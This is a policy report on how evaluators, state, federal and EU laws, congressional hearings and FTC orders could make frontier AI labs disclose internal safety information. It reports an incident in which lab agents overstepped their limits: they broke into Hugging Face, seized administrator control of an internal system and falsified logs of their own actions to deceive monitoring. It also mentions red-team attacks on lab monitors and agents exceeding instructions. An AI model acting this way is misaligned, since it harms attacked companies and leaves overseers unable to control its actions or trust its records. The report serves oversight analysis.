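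In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before already decided what to publish, while new evaluators must submit their reports for approval until they understand its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It told Reuters that it usually cuts confidential details and that evaluators may disclose when the cuts are large.

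Anthropic's rule that it must approve reports by first-time evaluators could matter more than its terms with METR, because most organisations that might want to evaluate the company have never done so. The rule would apply when they are starting out and readers know least about whether to trust them.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about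 model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

These terms come close to what the letter's signatories asked for. One weak point is their treatment of model architecture, which can be important evidence about safety. In the spring, METR relied on architectural details to establish that the four companies' best models could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down. If Anthropic redacted such details from a future report, readers would have to take METR's word for a similar conclusion.

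It is also too early to judge how the narrow categories work in practice. METR's heavily redacted assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic came out three weeks after the announcement, but under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. The work may have started under an older agreement. The next large assessment should show whether readers get more evidence under the new terms.

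Cotra, who worked on METR's inquiry at OpenAI, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Labs could then copy safety methods that work elsewhere, and scientists with nothing to gain from faster development could take part in setting standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the lab. She writes that anyone who reads the Hugging Face report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can, but that was not true of the November assessment.

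Cotra wants companies to learn from one another about safety, but a rival can use evidence about how AI speeds up research to speed up its own research. Anthropic made the November redactions for this reason. Better-drafted contracts won't remove this conflict. Someone has to decide whether the public's need to know outweighs the danger of helping a competitor, and under voluntary terms the lab usually decides.

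### Labs that stay outside

Even excellent terms bind only the labs that accept them. Charnock and colleagues warn that an embedded assessment may expose a developer to reputational and legal risks, and a lab that refuses one avoids those risks. Under a voluntary system, a careful lab that accepts an assessment can therefore look worse than a careless one that refuses.

The public record is already uneven. Between October 2025 and November 2026, every assessment of a single company on METR's list of updates covered OpenAI or Anthropic. Readers can learn about gaps in both companies' monitoring and in Anthropic's risk reports, but they have nothing comparable on xAI.

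The disclosure model implies that outsiders will think less of a lab that refuses, but only if they know it refused. METR let companies drop out of its Frontier Risk Report without disclosing that they had. This may have persuaded hesitant companies to take part, and METR might have had fewer than four participants otherwise. But it also hid refusals from readers, which removed the main deterrent to refusing. A public list of which labs evaluators had approached, and which had declined, would restore some of that deterrent without a law.

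A lab can be unusually open and still choose who examines it, though its refusals sometimes become public. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. Three days later, Amodei pledged to embed evaluators.

### A standards body run by the industry

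Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in talks about a collective solution, a standards body for the industry, before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), that would test advanced models before release.

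FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them. But federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency supervises it. Without such a law, a similar organisation for AI labs would have no power over a lab that chose not to join.

Self-policing can work without compulsory membership if companies fear one another's mistakes enough. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades members' plants. Every operator joined. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute with large improvements in safety. The operators knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, and a federal regulator could shut their plants.

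Frontier labs may be in a similar position after the Hugging Face break-in. But the nuclear institute kept its plant evaluations confidential, so outsiders learned little from them. An AI standards body could likewise make labs safer and leave independent researchers no better informed. Olson calls the technology industry's record of self-regulation mixed, citing Meta's largely toothless Oversight Board.

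Musk has suggested that labs test each other's models before release, and wants three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Rival engineers would know where to look for faults. But they would also have a commercial interest in what they found, and labs that worry about embedded evaluators leaking secrets are unlikely to welcome competitors' staff.

A body that could only test models would still need a way to make labs act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including channels for reporting failed checks and a requirement to fix deficiencies. The forum essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* is harsher. Apollo Research's published plan assumes that regulations require outside audits and action after worrying results, and the essay objects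 that no such regulations exist. Illinois's audit law now partly meets the assumption about audits.

The same essay argues that evaluators sometimes have an incentive to side with AI companies against regulation. This is plausible for any organisation that depends on a lab's goodwill, but the AI Evaluator Forum letter is some evidence against it. In that letter, the leaders of several evaluation groups and a member of METR's policy staff, signing in a personal capacity, asked for conditions that someone would enforce.

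### Contracts can change faster than statutes

Supporters of voluntary access can reply that its terms have improved faster than any legislature could have improved them. In October 2025, METR published a review of a pilot risk report that Anthropic had written about itself. By March 2026, one METR employee was testing Anthropic's live monitoring by attacking it, and by October, six METR employees had desks at the company. OpenAI kept its safeguards out of the Hugging Face inquiry in August, but less than two months later METR published a report on attacking OpenAI's monitoring system.

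A law written in 2025 might well have required the wrong thing. Most outside evaluation then meant testing a model through an API before release, and legislators would probably have copied that practice. Such a law would not have given anyone access to the agent logs that mattered in 2026. Legislators would still have to settle many details today. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside labs continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that labs explain any refusal to provide information. They also want a named senior employee to answer for the lab's response, and the board to hear about serious unresolved problems. Few of these ideas have been tried for long at a frontier lab, and if one works badly, two parties can revise a contract sooner than legislators can amend a law.

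The same flexibility lets a lab offer less. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises during a run of embarrassing incidents; Сизов counts a new case of agents exceeding their instructions every week or two from late August. Reuters notes that both were also seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible share offerings, when trust mattered a great deal to them. That pressure may ease, and labs may lose more by disclosing as their research becomes more valuable. Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators, but he or a successor could change that policy, and outsiders would have no statutory right to continue the work.

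## What do current and proposed laws make labs reveal, and to whom?

A lab can't withdraw from a statute as it can from an agreement. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, and bills are pending in Congress and Massachusetts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that such laws share core requirements. A developer must write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, check its models for dangerous abilities and take steps to prevent a catastrophe. The laws differ more on whether anyone outside the lab may check its work, and on who hires that person.

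### Three American states

SB 53 has been in force in California since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, it covers any company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a report with each new model that gives basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, publish a safety framework and follow it.

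The more sensitive material goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. Labs send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and they must report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. From January 2027 the office must report each year to the governor and legislature on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

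SB 53 lets a lab redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The lab must explain each redaction and keep the original for five years, but the law doesn't provide for routine review of whether the redaction was justified. It doesn't require an outside examiner either. A lab's framework must describe how it uses third parties, but a lab that hardly uses them could apparently comply by saying so. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's duties.

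New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it to resemble SB 53, and the two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, though New York exempts academic institutions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Labs have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has a section on rulemaking authority, so New York may be able to adjust some requirements without a new statute. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education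 (RAISE)* notes that the act creates no private right of action, so a researcher who thinks a lab has published too little can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the act.

New York's legislature had originally passed an audit requirement too. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. Illinois kept its requirement in SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Trade groups including NetChoice objected that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards, but Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The first audits are more than a year away, which weakens the objection somewhat but does not guarantee that there will be competent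 auditors by then.

The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a lab follows its own framework and makes the disclosures the law requires, so a lab with a vague or undemanding framework could pass. California may go further than either of the states that followed it. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a new proposal, the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

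### Europe's law and its code

The EU's AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

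The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A provider can sign the Code to show that it complies with the Act, or show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. A signatory can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early and failed to appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

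Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. An outside test of every minor update would waste scarce expertise, and a lab can't appoint evaluators who don't exist. But the lab makes the first judgement in each case, and few organisations are qualified to test, for example, whether a model could help with biological weapons. The lab has to send the AI Office a report on the model, so the office can question the lab's judgement, but the public may get only a summary.

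The Act gives the Commission itself much stronger powers. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, either directly or through independent experts it appoints. An evaluation may include access to source code. The experts work for the Commission, on questions it sets.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with four colleagues. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

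The bill puts developers into tiers according to their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Each year it must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied with its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor has access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, but the lab may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

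Developers that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion count as "very large" and must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to assess labs. The IVO judges both whether the lab's framework is good enough and whether the lab follows it, and it also assesses internal use of unreleased models. The test for a good enough framework is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the IVO's judgement.

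The lab would choose and hire its IVO, but some of the bill's rules would make the IVO less dependent on the lab than an invited evaluator is. The IVO would send each report to the lab and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, at least every six months, so the lab couldn't first ask for a milder draft. It would also have to describe any important limit on its access. The Under Secretary could revoke the IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the lab had failed to fix it. Because losing its licence could mean losing all its clients, the IVO would have a reason to report problems even when doing so might lead a lab to drop it.

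The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they think is too broad, and the Under Secretary may read the original. A university or newspaper can't request a review. IVO reports held by the government are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Labs can face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, including refusing to give an IVO access.

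### The Massachusetts evaluations

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate put frontier AI rules into a large economic development bill, as Section 164. The rules are based on *Senate No. 3178*, which closely follows SB 53 and its thresholds but sends the confidential reports to the state attorney general. The important additions come from Senator Rush's amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

The amendment would require large developers to publish a risk report every 180 days that covers both released models and substantially more capable internal ones. The report would have to contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. This standard is demanding enough that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report might have failed it, given METR's criticisms.

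An outside evaluator would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. It would have access to the lab's most capable models and the unredacted risk report, and the lab would have to give reasonable answers to its questions. It would also have to assess how far the models can automate AI research, judge whether the lab's redactions were appropriate and disclose any disagreement with the lab's claims. The evaluator, not the lab, would publish the public version, subject to redactions on the same grounds as in California. The lab would choose the evaluator and pay market rates unless the attorney general had arranged another source of money, such as a pooled fund.

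This is a stronger version of what METR did by invitation in 2026, and it would apply to labs that have never invited METR. But its enforcement has a weakness, because the Senate's July texts don't list refusing the evaluator access as a violation. They penalise missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. If a lab refused access, the attorney general might have to argue that the resulting report was inadequate.

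Labs disagree about the Massachusetts plan. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI prefers the Illinois law. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly check of a car's brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. OpenAI argues that these evaluations would delay models that defend against cyberattacks. But the provisions do not allow the state to halt development because of a bad evaluation, so any delay would probably come from preparing for the evaluations.

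The provision may never become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House passed its version without any frontier AI rules, and that the two chambers were still negotiating in early December. They have until 5 January 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills die. Even if a bill passes, the governor could veto individual sections, according to MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026).

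Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines a law that would go further than either bill in some respects. Labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Evaluators inside the lab could examine the model during that wait, before it helped build the next one. But the outline does not settle the matters that caused trouble in the voluntary agreements, such as the exact grounds for redaction.

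| Instrument and status | Who is covered | What the lab must show | Who receives it | Who picks and pays the examiner | What the public may see | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California: in force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Framework, model reports, internal-risk summaries, incidents within 15 days | Public; state emergency office | No examiner required | Redacted frameworks and model reports; anonymised incident data | Up to $1 million per violation |
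| RAISE Act, New York: takes effect January 2027 | Same thresholds; universities exempt | Broadly as in California; incidents within 72 hours | Public; Department of Financial Services | No examiner required | Framework and model reports | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315, Illinois: takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Framework, incidents within 72 hours, compliance with the framework | Public; state authorities; auditor | Lab | Safety plans, summaries of outside reviews | Civil penalties |
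| EU AI Act and Code: in force; signing the Code is optional | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Framework, model report, serious incidents, results of outside tests | AI Office | Lab, under the Code; the Commission can also appoint experts | Summaries where needed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act: pending in the US House | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and AI spending | Framework, incidents within 72 hours, internal risk; records, staff and systems for examiners | Public; Under Secretary of Commerce; examiners | Lab, from licensed IVOs in the top tier | Summaries and redacted reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
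| Section 164, Massachusetts: in negotiation until 5 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Risk report every 180 days, incidents within 15 days; top models for evaluators | Public; attorney general; evaluators | Lab, unless the state arranges other funding | Redacted reports; evaluator publishes its own | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Amodei's outline: no bill | Frontier labs | Risk assessments, models for testing, access for embedded evaluators | Government and evaluators | Depends on drafting | Depends on drafting | Depends on drafting; government could block training |

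### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of incident these laws are supposed to reveal. Goyal and colleagues state that it did not trigger California's reporting duty. The definitions in SB 53 mostly support their claim, though less clearly than Goyal and colleagues suggest.

Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model or the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there is no sign that they hurt anyone.

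The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. The break-in fits part of the definition well, which includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and cases in which a model evades its developer's control. But the risk must also be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage at Hugging Face was almost certainly far below $1 billion.

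The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which a lab must report if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception only for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exception is therefore narrower than Goyal and colleagues imply when they describe the law as concerned with behaviour outside an evaluation.

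Some of the agents falsified records of their own actions, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could argue that these were small experiments that did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The attorney general could reply that agents that can rewrite their own logs are harder to stop, particularly when hundreds of them are attacking another company together. OpenAI probably had no duty to report, but a court could decide otherwise.

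The public would have gained little in either case. The report would have been confidential, and the law requires only "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It might also have come after both public reports had appeared. A lab has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and the outside investigators learned of the falsified records only in mid-August. If OpenAI learned of them at the same time, its report would have been due around the end of August.

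New York's act closely follows California's, with a nearly identical definition of deception, so the answer there is likely to be similar. Illinois's audit would help more. An auditor could ask whether OpenAI followed its framework when it let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and again when it resumed testing on 7 July. But the auditor's findings might come many months later, and would depend on what OpenAI had promised in the framework.

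In Massachusetts, a loss of control would have to be reported even if it injured no one, provided it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in probably meets that test, and OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the attorney general. The next outside evaluator could then have asked about OpenAI's safeguards, which the company had excluded from METR's inquiry.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would treat any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, regardless of injury or risk. A lab would have 72 hours to report an incident once it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. If that was a loss of control, the report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the bill doesn't define "loss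 of control", and OpenAI might have argued that it was still in control because it could take the system offline, as it did.

An early report would not necessarily have prevented the attack. The government could have suspended the test only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which means a threat to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. Hugging Face would not have received a warning either, because neither SB 53 nor the two bills require a lab to tell a company that the lab's models are attacking it. The greater benefit would have come afterwards, when the Under Secretary could have ordered a special assessment by an IVO. Unlike METR, the IVO would have had a right to records, staff and systems, including those that show how managers responded.

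Europe's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn of their model's involvement. OpenAI had evidence of its agents' involvement by 20 July, so its deadline would have been about 25 July. But the AI Act mainly regulates models placed on the European market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, so it is debatable how far the duty applies to it. OpenAI had announced its agents' involvement on 21 July, so the report would have mattered mainly for details the company had left out.

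### The dispute over the FRONTIER Act's audits

The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. Republican sponsor Erin Houchin said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Her colleagues stressed that independent assessment would apply to a handful of companies and not to start-ups. OpenAI supports the bill.

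Critics had already attacked the audits proposed in a discussion draft that circulated in June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, who warned that an "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets and private records. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, thought that going without the verification organisations would be riskier. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the rules would have much effect without federal staff to enforce them.

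The July bill partly addresses Hedger's concern because it lets labs redact trade secrets before publication and restrict how examiners handle documents, though an examiner could still leak what it learned. Branch's objection is harder to dismiss. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for IVOs and would then have to judge applicants' methods, oversee their work, read their reports and settle disputes about redactions. Without enough qualified staff, the office would have to accept much of what it was told without checking.

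Assessors also may not yet be able to do the assessments well. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously hard to design. A licence might then make weak evidence look official. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary revoke a licence when technology makes an IVO's methods obsolete, and by requiring an annual report to Congress on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

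Critics object most strongly to the bill's effect on state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that states could no longer impose their own obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. The June draft had proposed a three-year ban on state rules for developing AI models, and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would also override state AI laws, in exchange for a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models.

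For access to internal information, replacing state law with the federal bill looks favourable in California and New York, which require no audit. The benefit is less clear in Massachusetts if Section 164 passes. Evaluators there would report about three times a year, compared with a federal minimum of two, and would publish their findings themselves. But the federal bill would give examiners broader access and enforce it with much larger fines.

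### Who chooses the question

None of these laws or bills gives independent researchers a right to investigate questions of their own choosing. SB 53 and RAISE let members of the public report an incident but do not entitle them to an answer. The Illinois auditor checks compliance. The IVOs and the Massachusetts evaluators would have real access rights and considerable freedom in how they use them, but only after a lab had hired them and only for catastrophic risk. The lab would also pay them, unless Massachusetts found another source of funding.

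The disclosures would still help some researchers. An economist forecasting AI progress could use the Massachusetts evaluators' findings on automated AI research, which would appear several times a year for every large lab. But if the economist thought the evaluators had measured the wrong thing, he or she could not get the underlying records to measure something else. A sociologist studying how a chatbot's political slant changed during training would get nothing from any of these instruments, because political slant is not a catastrophic risk.

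A specialist could gain access to a lab through an IVO, since the FRONTIER Act allows IVOs to subcontract parts of an assessment. A university group that studies deception in language models might benefit from this, but it would have to accept the same confidentiality rules as the IVO and work on the IVO's question.

The EU's Code comes closest to providing access for outsiders whom the labs don't pay. After a model's release, signatories are meant to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including the written reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards. They publish the criteria for applications and promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The Code thus combines a safe harbour with modest access. It covers only systemic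 risk and released models, and it doesn't include access to agent logs or staff. Labs decide which applicants to accept, and the commitments apply only to labs that have signed the Code.

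## Could hearings, lawsuits, whistleblowers or government testers supply the information instead?

Some opponents of a special law for AI labs think existing powers are enough. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this case to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Thierer (2023) wanted government to rely on the courts, product recalls and the law against unfair and deceptive practices, and to add no burdensome mandates until it had exhausted those options. Developers update some systems weekly or even daily, he wrote, so a compulsory audit could be obsolete before it was finished. He doubted that auditors could measure safety or privacy the way accountants check a ledger. He also feared that opponents of AI would use each review to delay it and that disclosure would expose trade secrets.

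Thierer wrote that agencies can already deal with harms "that are proven", but the evidence needed to prove a harm may be in a log that only the lab can read. So existing powers can replace a law only if they also reveal that evidence. That depends on whether they can force a lab to answer, whether the people using them know what to ask, how long they take, and whether independent researchers see the result.

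### Hearings and subpoenas

There is a good case for hearings as an alternative to new rules, though Thierer does not make it and nobody else seems to have argued it at length. A committee can issue a subpoena without suspecting a crime or consulting a judge. It can ask about anything on which Congress might legislate, including subjects that the frontier AI bills leave out, such as a chatbot's political slant. Witnesses who lie can go to prison. The committee can also publish what it obtains, and *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out this risk.

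The Senate has used this power successfully against an internet company. In October 2015 a subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site, about how it screened advertisements for sex. Backpage refused, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue, and a judge ordered the company to comply in August 2016. In January 2017, 15 months after the subpoena, the subcommittee published a report with internal emails showing that the company had deleted words suggesting that the person advertised was a child and then run the advertisements.

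Congress has mostly used weaker tools on AI labs. In September 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer invited technology executives and others to an AI forum closed to the press and the public. According to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*, 13 of the 22 reported guests ran technology companies, and senators could submit written questions but not question the guests directly. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected. The forum may have educated senators, but it put no internal information on the record.

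A public hearing a year later, on 17 September 2024, did better. A Senate subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, and two other witnesses. Saunders testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The public had no other way to learn this, but it had only his word, because the subcommittee did not obtain OpenAI's security records. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an eyewitness account, reports that the witnesses wanted protection for whistleblowers and a duty on labs to share test results, among other measures, so they evidently did not think hearings like theirs were enough.

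Many hearings are not meant to find facts. Congressional committees held four on AI in one week of September 2025. One of them, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), was a debate about whether federal law should override state rules on AI, with Thierer among the witnesses in favour.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, 29 House members sent OpenAI 23 questions, which The Next Web describes in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. They asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had taken unauthorised action, whether any model had left instructions to help later ones escape, and whether the models that the White House previews belonged to the same family as those in the break-in. These were good questions that took no inside knowledge to ask. But as members of the minority party they couldn't call a hearing or issue a subpoena, so OpenAI was free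 not to answer. The members complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs, and sent Anthropic a similar letter.

A Republican-led House committee had requested a briefing from OpenAI's chief executive, and in September senators from both parties sent the company separate demands for information, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported. At the end of that month, after AI executives met President Trump, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

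### The Congress that begins in January

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) predicts investigations rather than much major legislation, because Trump can still veto bills. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that Congress has typically relied on its investigative powers under divided government, and expects private companies to be among the targets. Morgan Lewis' *US Congressional Investigations Ahead of the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) lists regular testing of AI models and decisions to deploy frontier models among the topics that concern both parties.

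Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has announced that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks. She had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to find out how people could misuse AI products. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that in covert testing, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for attacks in the United States within 12 hours. The GAO published 61 pages, including the companies' replies.

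The GAO's investigators used products on sale, so they didn't need any lab's permission. Hassan's committee will therefore begin with black-box evidence. It would have to ask for internal records to learn why the safeguards failed and whether staff had warned that they would fail.

The subpoena plans that are furthest along concern Nvidia, a chip company. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what lawmakers have said they will investigate. The list has a category for AI companies, but its latest entries, from late November, are about whether Nvidia's chips reached China in breach of export controls. Both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he denied knowing of any diversion, that Warren disputed part of his testimony,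 and that subpoenas for Nvidia's board looked likely. An executive's sworn answer is worth more than a press release, but a committee still needs documents to check it. Committees also have limited time, some of which will go to Nvidia.

If a lab refused a subpoena, Congress might struggle to enforce it. A chamber can refer the refusal to the Justice Department for prosecution, but Arnold & Porter suggests that Trump's Justice Department may be less likely to act on a referral from a Democratic chair. Congress can also sue to enforce a subpoena, as it did with Backpage, but seldom does. The main pressure is publicity, which should work fairly well on a lab that wants customers and regulators to trust it, but less well when releasing the documents would make the lab look worse than refusing.

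A determined committee could probably investigate one incident thoroughly, including managers' conduct, which OpenAI kept out of METR's inquiry. It would be much slower than an invited evaluator. METR and Redwood Research published four weeks after reaching their agreement with OpenAI, while a hearing in January would come more than five months after the company announced that its agents were responsible. A committee is also unlikely to ask every lab every quarter how much AI is speeding up its research.

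### Orders from agencies

An agency can ask several companies the same questions at once and require written answers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, can use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to report on their business even if it suspects no wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and gave them 45 days to reply.

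A year later, the FTC's staff published a report describing how the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and commitments from the AI developers to spend the investment on the cloud companies' computing services. The staff also warned that the cloud companies might see sensitive technical information about the models that nobody else could get. The inquiry was about competition, and the FTC did not ask for what a safety researcher would want, such as agent logs. The public got the staff's findings but not the companies' answers, because the FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

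In September 2025 the FTC used the same power on seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. This time it asked how they tested for and monitored harm to children, so the FTC can clearly demand safety information.

It could also do so regularly. For decades the FTC has used compulsory orders to collect sales and advertising figures from the largest cigarette manufacturers, and has published the totals. Nothing obvious would stop it from ordering frontier labs to report each year on internal deployment, incidents and the share of research done by AI, and then publishing aggregate figures. This is a strong argument against the need for a new disclosure duty, and supporters of a statute rarely address it.

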